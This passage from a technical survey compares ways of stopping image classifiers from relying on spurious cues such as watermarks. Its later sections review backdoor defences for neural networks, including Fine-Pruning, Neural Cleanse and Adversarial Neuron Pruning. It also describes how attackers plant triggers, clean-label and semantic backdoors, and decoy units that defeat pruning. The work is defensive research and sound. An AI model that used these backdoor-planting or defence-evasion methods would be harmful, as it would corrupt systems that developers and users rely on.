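Pruning units and silencing attention heads both aim to keep information about the artifact from reaching the end of the network. This may be unnecessary, because a network can detect a watermark and still give the right label as long as the detection does not affect any class's score. If so, a developer can correct the classifier by changing only the weights that turn features into class scores.

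The last layer of most classifiers is simple enough to make this practical. By that point, the network has reduced the image to a list of activations $\varphi_1(x), \dots, \varphi_D(x)$, with $D = 2{,}048$ in ResNet-50. The score for class $k$ is a weighted sum,

$$f_k(x) = b_k + \sum_{j=1}^{D} w_{kj}\,\varphi_j(x),$$

and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Since no further layer follows, the effect of an edit is easy to calculate: setting $w_{kj}$ to zero removes exactly $w_{kj}\,\varphi_j(x)$ from the score.

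Such an edit can also affect fewer classes than pruning. Deleting the watermark unit that Dreyer and colleagues found would affect all four classes that use it. If a unit like this is in the last hidden layer, the developer can set its weight for one class to zero and keep the other three weights. However, any other classifier built on the same activations needs its own repair, as Kauffmann and colleagues argued.

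### Subtracting harmful components

A cue often affects many units at once, so Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, look for combinations of units. They start from the products $\psi_{kj}(x) = w_{kj}\varphi_j(x)$, which are the units' contributions to the score for class $k$. Over the training images of that class, they compute the average contributions $\bar\psi_k$ and the principal components $v_1, v_2, \dots$, the directions in which the contributions vary most. Component $l$ adds

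$$\alpha_l(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_{lj}\Big)\,\big\langle \psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k,\; v_l \big\rangle$$

to the class score, and the full score is a constant plus the sum of all the $\alpha_l$. A component often corresponds to a subgroup of the training images. One component for "hummingbird" responds to bird feeders, which are visible in about 15% of that class's images.

People then decide which components are harmful. Neuhaus and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small adversarial changes to its input, because images optimised to raise a score in such a network look like real objects instead of noise. For each component, they altered a plain grey image to increase $\alpha_l$. A labeller saw this generated image, the five training images with the highest $\alpha_l$, and heatmaps for all six. The labeller marked the component as harmful if the generated image mainly showed something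 other than the class object, the training images consistently showed the same thing, and the heatmaps fell mostly outside the object. Labelling the ten candidate components in each class took about 45 seconds, so all of ImageNet took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 harmful components remained in 230 classes.

The repair, SpuFix, subtracts whatever these components add to the score. If $S_k$ is the set of harmful components for class $k$,

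$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\{\alpha_l(x), 0\}.$$

Suppose graffiti raises two units' contributions to "freight car" along the direction $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. If an image's contributions exceed the class average by $(3, 4)$, $\alpha = 1.4 \times 5 = 7$, and SpuFix lowers the score by 7. If they differ from the average by $(4, -3)$, which is at right angles to $v$, $\alpha = 0$ and the score does not change.

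Subtracting both positive and negative values of $\alpha_l$ would be equivalent to changing the weights. SpuFix subtracts only the positive values, so it needs a small extra calculation for every image. SpuFix also leaves the average $\bar\psi_k$ in the score. A cue present in every training image of a class would be part of that average, so no component would capture it. This should not be a problem for the carton watermark, which Linhardt and colleagues found in fewer than half of the carton images.

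The labels also work for other ImageNet classifiers. For each harmful component, Neuhaus and colleagues find the direction in the new network's contributions that varies most closely with $\alpha_l$ across the class's training images. A formula gives this direction without any new labeling or retraining.

Spurious ImageNet, a dataset built to measure the effect, covers 100 of the harmful features. For each feature, it has 75 photographs that show the feature but not the class object, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird. The score is an AUC for how well the predicted class probability separates these photographs from test images of the class. A network that ignored the feature should score close to 1.

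| Network | AUC, before → after | ImageNet accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.630 → 0.763 | 57.4% → 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 → 0.819 | 84.8% → 84.8% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 → 0.907 | 87.1% → 87.1% |
| EVA-G/14 | 0.919 → 0.925 | 89.8% → 89.8% |

SpuFix barely lowers accuracy, but most of the reliance on shortcuts remains. It closed 36% of the gap to a perfect AUC in the robust ResNet-50, 21% in VOLO-D5 and only 7% in EVA-G/14. The result for the robust ResNet-50 is probably too favorable, because Neuhaus and colleagues chose the test photographs from those with the highest $\alpha_l$ in that network, and SpuFix subtracts $\alpha_l$. They regard part of the network's 0.6-point loss in accuracy as a good sign, because in some test images of "balance beam" and "puck" the object is outside the cropped picture, so the original network could only have been right by using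 the surroundings.

Most of the examples are parts of the scene, such as graffiti, eucalyptus leaves and jets of water. A watermark on some of a class's images should produce a component in the same way, but the results do not include a separate figure for watermarks.

### A last layer that a person can read

With 2,048 weights per class, nobody can check an ordinary last layer by eye. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, keep the trained features but fit a new last layer that uses few of them. They add a penalty to the usual training loss,

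$$\lambda\left[\frac{1-\rho}{2}\sum_j w_j^2 + \rho\sum_j |w_j|\right],$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\rho$ the balance between its two terms. The absolute values push many weights to exactly zero. Wong and colleagues increase $\lambda$ until accuracy on validation images is about to fall more than 5% below the best they can reach, which leaves 20 to 30 features per ImageNet class.

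Replacing the ordinary last layer of a standard ResNet-50 with a sparse one lowered accuracy from 74.0% to 72.2%. When only the ten largest weights for each class were kept, accuracy was 69.8% with the sparse layer and 58.5% with the ordinary one. Inspecting only the largest weights of an ordinary layer can therefore be misleading about which features the network uses.

The sparse layer was also easier for people to understand. Wong and colleagues showed crowd workers five features that the network used for an unnamed class, then asked which of three images the network would match most strongly to that class. The workers chose correctly 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the ordinary one, compared with 33% for guessing. Other workers described what a feature's top images had in common and judged whether it belonged to the object or its surroundings. Their answers showed that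 the network associated chain-link fences with "ballplayer" and water with "snorkel". Adding these patterns to other images changed the predictions accordingly.

Once someone has found a bad feature, they can correct the layer by changing a single weight. Wong and colleagues report that setting one feature to zero would correct more than 30% of the sparse network's errors, but the feature can differ for each image and is chosen with knowledge of the right answer. The result shows that many errors depend on a single feature, not that one permanent edit would fix 30% of them. A permanent edit would also have to preserve correct predictions on images where that feature helps.

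One of their examples, from text classification, shows that a repair of this kind can reverse a cue's effect instead of removing it. Other researchers had retrained a model for detecting toxic comments so that it would stop treating the names of religions and other identity groups as signs of toxicity. The sparse layer showed that the retrained model treated these names as evidence against toxicity. Adding "christianity" to comments that the sparse version had correctly labelled toxic changed the prediction to non-toxic 74% of the time.

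### Editing a single weight

Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, reduce the edit to one weight per class. They treat the cue as if it were a class of its own. To find the weight that matters most for it, they copy the network, replace the copy's last layer with one that predicts the cue, and train only that layer. For each weight $e$ in the copy's last layer, they then calculate a score for the cue class $c$:

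$$\Gamma^c(e) = \frac{H(G(e))}{H(A(e))}\; G^c(e)\, A^c(e).$$

$A^c(e)$ is the total activation passing through the weight on images of class $c$, and $G^c(e)$ is the total size of the loss gradient with respect to the weight on the same images. $H$ is the entropy across classes, which is low when one class accounts for most of the total and high when the classes contribute equally. Dividing by $H(A)$ favours units that are active mainly for one class. With two classes, a 90/10 split in activation gives about twice the score of an even split, other things being equal. $H(G)$ is in the numerator because a weight that affects the loss on many classes helps distinguish more pairs of classes.

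The researchers then edit the matching weight in the original network. If $w$ is the weight vector for the class and $w_j$ the chosen weight, the replacement is

$$w_j' = -\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2 - w_j^2 + 1}{w_j}.$$

If $w = (2, 1)$, where the first unit detects the cue and the second detects the object, the formula gives $w_1' = -(5 - 4 + 1)/2 = -1$. On a graph with the two activations as horizontal axes and the class score as height, the original scores form a plane perpendicular to the vector $(2, 1, -1)$, and the new scores form one perpendicular to $(-1, 1, -1)$. The dot product of these vectors is $-2 + 1 + 1 = 0$, so the planes are perpendicular. Hakemi and colleagues argue that the chosen weight then no longer helps distinguish images for that class.

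The actual scores suggest something different.

| Image | Activations | Original score | Weight set to 0 | Weight set to −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue only | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Object only | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Object and cue | (1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Setting the weight to zero makes the class ignore the cue, while setting it to −1 makes the cue count against the class. Wong and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in the toxicity model. The right angle also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling both weights and halving both activations leaves every original score the same, but the formula then gives a different edited network.

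Hakemi and colleagues do not usually apply the full replacement. A rate $r$ between 0 and 1 mixes the new weight with the old one:

$$w_j(r) = r\,w_j' + (1-r)\,w_j .$$

In the example, this is $2 - 3r$, which reaches zero at $r = 2/3$. In general, the weight reaches zero at $r = w_j^2/(\lVert w\rVert^2 + 1)$, which is very small when a class has 2,048 weights of similar size. If every weight were 0.03, full replacement would change the chosen weight to about −95, and even $r = 0.13$ would change it to about −12. The edits that worked best may therefore have turned the chosen unit into strong evidence against a class. This could help when many other units also detect the cue, because one large negative weight can offset their combined effect, but only while those units' activations rise and fall together.

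The method did well on three standard tests. Waterbirds pairs birds with misleading backgrounds. In CelebA, the classifier has to recognise blond hair in celebrity portraits, and blond men are rare. In MetaShift, the training images show dogs with benches or bicycles and cats with sofas or beds, while the test images show both animals with shelves. The table gives the worst-group accuracies that Hakemi and colleagues report, including those for a method that retrains the whole last layer on balanced data.

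| Network | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.3% | 48.8% | 62.1% |
| Single-weight edit | 93.2% | 84.9% | 78.3% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 72.8% |

These gains are large for such a small edit, though average accuracy on CelebA fell from about 96% to 90%. The cues are backgrounds and a personal attribute, not watermarks or overlaid text, so the results do not directly show that the edit works on artifacts. A watermark might be easier to isolate than a background because it has little in common with the object, but no one seems to have tried the single-weight edit on watermarks.

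### Does the edit really need no group labels?

Group labels record both the class of an image and whether it contains the cue. Hakemi and colleagues list their method as needing none, but they explain in a footnote that they mean labels for the original training data. Their method still needs labels at two points.

The copied network needs examples labelled with the cue, and these can come from any source. For Waterbirds, the researchers used separate photographs of land and water. For CelebA, they used the collection's own gender labels for all 202,599 images, so the labels seem to have included the test images. Since CelebA also has hair colour labels, this amounts to having a group label for every image.

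Choosing $r$ needs group labels more directly. Hakemi and colleagues search for the best value and reject a rate if it lowers average accuracy too much relative to the gain in the worst group, or if a different group becomes the worst. Applying this rule requires measuring accuracy by group. The best rate was 13 for Waterbirds and 65 for CelebA, apparently in per cent, but 0.0199 for MetaShift, and higher rates reduced worst-group accuracy. The researchers count group labels on validation images as a requirement of rival methods. By the same standard, the single-weight edit requires them too, although a small set might be enough to choose one number.

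This requirement is modest for a known artifact, because a developer who can add a watermark to images that already have class labels gets group labels without further annotation.

### The digit that would not go away

The single-weight edit also assumes that one feature responds mostly to the cue and little else. Hakemi and colleagues tested this with a classifier that sorts handwritten digits into even and odd. They tried to remove one digit at a time, so that the network would stop classifying that digit correctly but still classify the others correctly.

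This worked for every digit except 3, which the network still classified correctly more often than it should have. The researchers suspect that 3 shares all its high-level features with 8, in which case no weight would belong only to 3. The iStockphoto watermark could cause a similar problem, because Boreiko and colleagues found that its lines resemble features of bows and safety pins.

CelebA fits this explanation. In a plot of the network's final activations, images with and without the cue are less clearly separated in CelebA than in Waterbirds or MetaShift. CelebA also needed a high rate and was the only one of the three tests on which retraining the layer did better.

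### Retraining the layer on balanced data

Retraining the whole last layer avoids having to find the right weight. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, 2022) introduced this method as deep feature reweighting. The method assumes that a network trained on misleading data still learns useful features of the object but gives them too little weight. The developer freezes everything before the last layer, then fits a new last layer by logistic regression on a small set of images in which the cue does not predict the class. If half the cartons and half the crates have a watermark, using the watermark does not help the new layer separate them. The retraining takes minutes on a single GPU.

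Last-layer retraining needs data that are balanced across groups. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) finds no improvement over the original network when the retraining images have the same mix of groups as the training images. It attributes the success of some versions that use no group labels mainly to retraining data that happen to be better balanced. Consistent with this, Zheng, Ye and Zhang report in *ShortcutProbe* that deep feature reweighting with class labels but no group labels reached only 72.2% worst-group accuracy on CelebA. Hakemi and colleagues list 88.3% for the version with group labels.

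*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) argues that the method acts largely as pruning, because the new layer gives many units a weight of zero. But the new layer keeps some units that respond to both a skin lesion and the coloured patch beside it. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert tested the argument on skin-lesion photographs in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025). The hardest group there is again malignant lesions with an added patch.

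They gave each unit in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 a "spurious score", the share of the unit's heatmap that falls on the patch, averaged over 50 images. They then compared deleting the units that scored above 0.7 with several kinds of retraining.

| Edit to the last layer | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 84% |
| Patch units deleted | 40% | 85% |
| Fine-tuned on balanced data | 51% | 84% |
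| Patch units deleted, then fine-tuned | 56% | 85% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 71% | 79% |

Deleting the obvious patch detectors helped very little. Deep feature reweighting helped far more and set 80% of the layer's weights to zero, but it does not seem to single out patch detectors, since the average spurious score barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.39. In a vision transformer, deep feature reweighting removed 89% of the weights and raised worst-group accuracy from 16% to 76%, while the average spurious score rose slightly, from 0.23 to 0.26.

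Le and colleagues conclude that both retraining and the single-weight edit change how units combine but do not truly eliminate the learned cue. The evidence supports the first claim better than the second, because the spurious score measures where a unit responds, not its weight. If two units each have an activation of 2 on the patch, with weights of 1 and −1, both keep high spurious scores, but together they add nothing to the class score. The patch is then still detectable but no longer affects the prediction, which is all a last-layer repair needs. The repair was incomplete in any case, since worst-group accuracy was still eight points below the average after deep feature reweighting.

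### Finding biased units from the network's errors

Deep feature reweighting needs group labels to build a balanced set. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, use the network's own errors instead. For unit $i$ and class $y$, they calculate

$$\delta_i^y = \operatorname{median}(\text{activation on misclassified images of } y) - \operatorname{median}(\text{activation on correctly classified images of } y).$$

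Suppose a network often mistakes waterbirds on land for landbirds. A unit that detects land might have a median activation of 1.5 on misclassified waterbirds and 0.2 on correctly classified ones, a difference of $\delta = 1.3$. Zheng and colleagues call a unit biased if $\delta$ is above zero for any class. They set all such units to zero and retrain the last layer on equal numbers of images from each class.

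The method can also remove legitimate features. A landbird with a duck-like bill might strongly activate a bill detector and be misclassified. If enough misclassified landbirds are like this, the bill detector gets a positive score, even though such bills are good evidence for waterbirds. Zheng and colleagues argue that, in a well-defined task, a unit biased for one class cannot be a core feature of another, but errors often come from a real resemblance between classes. The method should work best when the cue causes most of the errors.

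The table shows worst-group accuracy for different choices of data. The original networks scored 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA.

| Images used to find biased units | Images used for retraining | Biased units set to zero? | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Training | Yes | 78.0% | 58.5% |
| Validation | Training | No | 82.7% | 53.9% |
| Validation | Training | Yes | 92.2% | 83.1% |
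| Half of validation | Other half | Yes | 92.5% | 87.3% |

On CelebA, most of the improvement comes from zeroing the units, since retraining without zeroing them reached only 53.9%. The best result is close to the 87.0% that Zheng and colleagues list for deep feature reweighting, which uses group labels. Average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 90.3%, compared with 92.6% for deep feature reweighting.

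Finding the units requires images that the network has not trained on, because a network that has memorised its training images makes few errors on them, which leaves little to compare. The new images must also include cases in which the cue misleads the network, and a developer whose validation images all come from the same source as the training images may have very few. For example, ImageNet's validation images of cartons without watermarks would show which cartons the network misses, but not which other objects it mistakes for cartons because they have a watermark.

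Partial suppression did not work. When Zheng and colleagues multiplied the biased activations on CelebA by 0.2 instead of zero, worst-group accuracy was 71.5%, about the same as with no suppression (73.0%). The retrained layer can compensate by making the corresponding weights five times as large. The partial rate in the single-weight edit does not have this problem because no retraining follows.

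*ShortcutProbe* also avoids group labels but does not delete units. It searches the final activations for directions shared by images that belong to different classes but receive the same prediction, then retrains the last layer so that those directions no longer predict the class. With half the validation images, it raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 45.6% to 83.4%. On chest X-rays grouped by race and gender, it raised worst-group accuracy from 22.0% to 75.0%.

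All these methods depend on the information that reaches the last layer. If the network learned little about the object because the artifact was an easier clue, new weights cannot supply what is missing. Le and colleagues point out that this problem is hard to notice while the artifact keeps overall accuracy high. The information may also be present in earlier layers but lost before the last one. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) therefore select features from every layer and train the final classifier on those, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard tests.

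## Treating the artifact as a backdoor

Artifact cues usually get into a dataset by accident, but security researchers also study cues that an attacker adds on purpose. The attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to some of the training images so that the network learns to predict a chosen class whenever the trigger appears. This hidden rule is called a backdoor. The network still classifies images without the trigger correctly, so its accuracy on them, called clean accuracy, doesn't reveal the backdoor. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of images with the trigger that the network assigns to the chosen class.

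In the simplest attacks, the attacker gives the marked images false labels. In clean-label attacks, the attacker marks only images that already belong to the chosen class, so their labels stay correct. An attacker who wanted a backdoor for "carton" could paste Chinese characters across photographs of cartons, and the resulting training set would look much like the real ImageNet. The reason the characters are there doesn't affect training, so the network should learn the same kind of rule from either dataset. A tool that removes a planted trigger should therefore also remove an accidental watermark.

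*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), a review, proposes reusing backdoor defences in this way but does not test the idea. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists pruning as one way to repair a network that has already learned a shortcut. The layer rewriting of Yang, Akhtar and colleagues greatly reduced the effect of both a planted backdoor trigger and an artifact, the coloured patches beside skin lesions. It needs an example of the artifact, however, while many backdoor defences need only clean images.

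### Pruning the units that clean images leave quiet

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, start from the observation that triggers tend to activate units that are almost silent on clean images. Their defence has four steps:

1. Run clean images through the network and record the average activation of each unit in the last convolutional layer.
2. Delete the units one at a time, starting with the quietest.
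3. Stop when accuracy on the clean images falls by more than a set amount.
4. Fine-tune what is left of the network on clean images.

They tested it on three planted triggers: a pair of sunglasses in face recognition, a noise pattern in recordings of spoken digits, and a Post-it note on traffic signs. When accuracy was allowed to fall by at most 4%, pruning alone reduced the attacks' success rates to 0%, 13% and 35%. For the traffic signs, any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker. The table compares fine-tuning alone with the full method.

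| Task | Attack success, no repair | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

The full method lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Fine-tuning alone is unreliable because it barely changes the weights that matter. In the notation used earlier for ablation, the gradient of the loss $L$ for the weight from unit $k$ to unit $j$ is

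$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{jk}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j}\,a_k .$$

If unit $k$ detects only the trigger, $a_k$ is zero on every clean image. The gradient is then also zero, so fine-tuning doesn't change the weight, but pruning removes such units.

The success rate dropped sharply only after the researchers deleted between 68% and 82% of the layer's units. These networks evidently had plenty of spare capacity, but not every network does. Neural Cleanse, which proposes another defence, reports that Fine-Pruning quickly reduced the accuracy of its own traffic-sign network.

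Liu and colleagues also designed an attack to defeat the pruning step. The attacker trains a clean network, deletes its least active units, and trains the backdoor into the remaining units. The attacker then restores the deleted units as decoys, lowering their biases so they stay inactive. A defender who prunes the least active units removes only the decoys. In face recognition, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time pruning affected the backdoor. Fine-tuning works better against this attack because clean images activate the units that carry the backdoor, so training can change those units' weights. After pruning and fine-tuning, the backdoor's success rate was 0% for faces and spoken digits and 37% for traffic signs.

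### Reconstructing the trigger and unlearning it

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, try to recover the trigger from the network itself. A backdoor gives every image a short route to the attacker's class, so a small change should be enough to move any image there. For each class $t$, they search for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$ that turn an image $x$ into

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot \Delta ,$$

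where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. They minimise

$$\ell\big(t, f(x')\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

over a set of clean images. The first term is low when the network $f$ assigns the altered images to class $t$, and the second favours a small mask.

This gives one candidate trigger per class. The method then compares mask sizes to find suspicious triggers. A mask's anomaly index is the distance between its size and the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. An index above 2 suggests a backdoor if the mask is smaller than the median. If five classes need masks of size 100, 110, 95, 105 and 20, the median is 100 and the median distance is 5. The last class has an index of $80/7.4$, or about 11, well above the threshold.

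The defender can then use the reconstructed trigger to retrain the network or to choose which units to prune. Wang and colleagues prune the units whose activation increases most when the trigger is present. In their traffic-sign network, the top 1% of units in the second-to-last layer were enough to make the attack work, but stopping it required deleting almost 30% of the layer's units, evidently because many others could also trigger the misclassification. This lowered accuracy by 5 points. Pruning the last convolutional layer worked better, deleting at most 8% of the units and lowering accuracy by less than 0.8 points.

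Retraining, which they call unlearning, uses a tenth of the training data. They add the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of those images, keep the correct labels, and train for one pass. The table shows the attack success rate (%) after this retraining and after two variants of it.

| Network and trigger | Before | Reconstructed trigger | Original trigger | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
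| Digits, white square | 99.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 93.4 |
| Traffic signs, white square | 97.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 95.7 |
| YouTube faces, white square | 97.2 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 95.1 |
| Public figures, white square | 97.0 | 6.1 | 1.4 | 93.3 |
| VGG faces, square | 99.9 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 10.9 |
| VGG faces, text and symbol | 97.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The last trigger is a poor guide to real watermarks, even though it was designed to look like one. Its attackers retuned a finished network around a few chosen neurons, and training on clean images was enough to undo this. The networks in the first four rows learned the white squares by training on marked images, which is also how the carton watermark was learned. Training on clean images alone did almost nothing to remove those squares.

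A developer who already knows the artifact can skip reconstructing it, which is the part of the method specific to backdoors. The column for the original trigger covers this case, and its results are generally slightly better. But unlearning then means adding the watermark to images of many classes and fine-tuning every weight, which is ordinary training with extra data rather than a direct edit.

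Reconstruction would be more useful for artifacts that nobody has noticed. But it searches for small triggers, and on the traffic signs it stopped working when the square covered more than about a fifth of the image. The characters on the carton photographs run across the middle of the picture, so they may be too large. The search also returns the smallest pattern that works, which may not resemble the real one. For the text and symbol, the recovered mask was about a sixth the size of the original and in a different place.

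### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

Both of these methods choose units by how active they are, whereas Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, choose them by how many errors a small change to their weights can cause. They multiply each unit's incoming weights by $1+\delta$ and its bias by $1+\xi$, with $\delta$ and $\xi$ each between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and look for the values that cause the most errors on clean images. Under these changes, backdoored networks made more errors than a clean network, and most of their errors were predictions of the attacker's class, even though no image contained the trigger.

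For example, a hypothetical unit might have a weighted input of 5 and a bias of −5.2 on a clean image. The sum is negative, so the unit outputs zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the input can rise to 7 and the bias to −3.12, and the unit then outputs 3.88. If the unit detects the trigger, the network now behaves as if the trigger were present.

To decide what to prune, Wu and Wang give each unit a mask $m_i$ between 0 and 1 that scales its incoming weights. They then solve

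$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\,L(m\odot w,\,b) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi\in[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^n} L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big],$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases, $n$ is the number of units and $L$ is the loss on clean images. The first term keeps the network accurate. The second asks it to stay accurate under the worst small changes, which is easier without the sensitive units. In each round, the method takes one step towards the worst changes and one step to improve the masks. After 2,000 rounds, it prunes every unit with a mask below 0.2 by setting its incoming weights to zero. The bias stays, so a pruned unit gives the same constant output for every image.

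They tested the method on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The repair used 500 clean images, 1% of the training set, and $\alpha = 0.2$. These are averages over six attacks:

| Repair | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 94.0% |
| Fine-tuning, low learning rate | 12.4% | 90.5% |
| Fine-tuning, high learning rate | 3.0% | 87.0% |
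| Fine-Pruning | 21.3% | 92.0% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 1.2% | 92.5% |

Against one of these attacks, the method removed 233 of the network's 4,810 units. It needed no training afterwards, so it is a direct edit. The results include two clean-label attacks, in which the trigger appeared only on correctly labeled images of one class, as a natural watermark does. Their success rates fell from 99.9% to 4.0% and from 94.3% to 0.3%. This is good evidence that the method can work even when the training labels are correct.

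The search for damaging changes must be neither too weak nor too strong. With ten steps per round instead of one, one attack succeeded 31% of the time after the repair rather than 0.5%, because so many units became sensitive that the method could no longer pick out the right ones. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would not notice this failure, but a developer can test for it directly if they know the watermark.

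Other defences rank units by Shapley value, a measure from game theory that accounts for redundant units. The method deletes units one at a time in many random orders and averages the effect of deleting each unit. In the earlier example of the airliner with "truck" written on it, each of the three text units would score zero if deleted alone, because the prediction changes only when a second one is deleted. In a random order, each has a one-in-three chance of being the second of the three to be deleted, so each has a Shapley value of one third. *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2024) instead chooses units by the size of their weights.

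### Where a watermark differs from a trigger

All these methods depend on repair images that do not contain the trigger. This is reasonable for a planted trigger, since the defender can collect images that the attacker never touched. But natural artifacts are often in the developer's own validation images, because those usually come from the same source as the training images, and they appear there with their usual class. Fine-tuning on such images does not push the model to rely less on the artifact, and the first term in Adversarial Neuron Pruning favors keeping the artifact detector, because deleting it would raise the loss.

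The invented figures below show the effect on Fine-Pruning. A fifth of the images used for the repair have a watermark, and none has the planted trigger.

| What the unit detects | Average activation, no watermark | Average activation, watermark | Average, all repair images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A rare type of handle | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Edges of lids | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
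| Watermark | 0 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Watermark and window bars | 1.5 | 8 | 2.8 |

Suppose deleting the lid unit would lower accuracy past the limit. Fine-Pruning removes the trigger detector and the handle detector, then stops. Both watermark units remain, and the network has lost a legitimate feature. If the developer first removes the watermarked images, the pure watermark detector averages zero and is among the first units pruned. The unit that also responds to window bars still averages 1.5, more than the lid unit, so it stays.

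Ranking the units by the difference between the two middle columns would find both watermark detectors, with scores of 8 and 6.5. Neural Cleanse ranks units this way using its reconstructed trigger, and Kauffmann and colleagues used a similar method to choose the text filters they removed from CLIP. But this method requires knowing the artifact, and deleting the mixed unit would also remove the response to window bars. Such mixing may be common, since Dreyer and colleagues linked a watermark unit to several classes. A natural artifact may share units with useful features without anyone intending it, while an attacker has to make an effort to build a backdoor that does.

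The first problem is easier to solve than the second. ImageNet's validation images of cartons happen to have no Chinese characters. When the artifact is known, a developer can usually sort the images or cover the marks. The MILAN experiment did neither, and the class names on its validation images protected the most important text detectors.

Planted triggers are also stronger cues than most natural artifacts. In a typical attack, every training image with the trigger has the attacker's chosen label, and the trained model gives that label to more than 90% of the triggered images it is tested on. By contrast, the text logo in Kauffmann and colleagues' truck classifier lowered accuracy by only 4.5 points when it appeared on every image. The units that carry such a weak cue may not stand out under Adversarial Neuron Pruning, since even a clean network makes some errors when the method perturbs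 its units to maximize its loss.

Neural Cleanse also has difficulty with ordinary datasets, because it looks for a class that differs from the rest and many classes may have shortcuts. On traffic signs, it became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 classes had planted triggers. In ImageNet, Neuhaus and colleagues found harmful features in 230 of 1,000 classes. If five classes all have shortcuts and need masks of size 20, 25, 18, 22 and 15, the highest anomaly index is 1.7, and the method flags none of them.

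### Artifacts learned from a handful of images

Rare artifacts fit the backdoor assumptions better than common ones. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a pattern to a few training images of one class and left the labels unchanged. Their spurious score is the share of test images for which adding the same pattern raises the predicted probability of that class by more than $1/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes.

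In training sets of 50,000 or 60,000 images, one to three images marked with a pattern of strong random noise were enough to raise the score significantly. Noise spread over the whole picture was generally easier to learn than a small mark in one place. Clean accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy on images with the pattern began to drop further at around 10 to 100 marked examples, so a measurable link does not always mean many wrong predictions.

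They also tested natural scenes by removing every training photograph with a particular setting, such as autumn, then putting a few back for a single class. When they put back ten, the network assigned significantly more test images with that setting to that class in five of nine trials. An accidental pattern in a few images can therefore behave like a weak backdoor, and ordinary accuracy tests would not detect it.

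Rarity helps with pruning because it keeps the detector's average output low. If ten images in 40,000 have the pattern, a unit that outputs 8 on those images and zero on all others averages 0.002. Fine-Pruning would delete that unit early even if the developer had not sorted the images. Yang and colleagues did not test pruning, but they tried two methods for removing the influence of particular training images from a finished network, and neither was effective. Stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and adding noise to the images during training both helped, but both require retraining the network.

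### Triggers made from natural features

A semantic backdoor uses a feature that already occurs in photographs as its trigger. An attacker might label all the green cars in a training set as frogs without altering any pixels. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation*, planted 14 such backdoors in networks trained on six image collections. The triggers included plaid shirts, kangaroos on grass and the digit 8 on a blue background.

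Neural Cleanse failed on all 14 networks: it classified 13 as clean and flagged the wrong class in the other. It also wrongly flagged three of seven clean networks. Sun and colleagues suggest that it failed because a natural feature has no fixed size and is often not small.

Adversarial Neuron Pruning did better. The researchers count six backdoors as removed, but one of these repairs left the backdoor with a 21% success rate, and another lowered clean accuracy by 19 points. On five of the remaining networks, the method did not change the success rate. Deep feature reweighting, which retrains the last layer, reduced the success rate below 15% on four networks. Some measurements are coarse. For the green cars, every reported change is a multiple of one seventh, so the test may have used only seven images.

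The researchers' own method, SODA, reduced all 14 success rates to zero and lowered clean accuracy by about two points on average. It adds 1 to the output of each unit in the last hidden layer and records how every class score changes. This shows a unit's effect even if no clean image activates it. SODA then looks for a class whose pattern of effects across the units is unlike the others'. In the network that classified a blue 8 as a 3, the pattern for "3" had a correlation of 0.45 with those of the other classes, compared with 0.60 to 0.74 for the rest.

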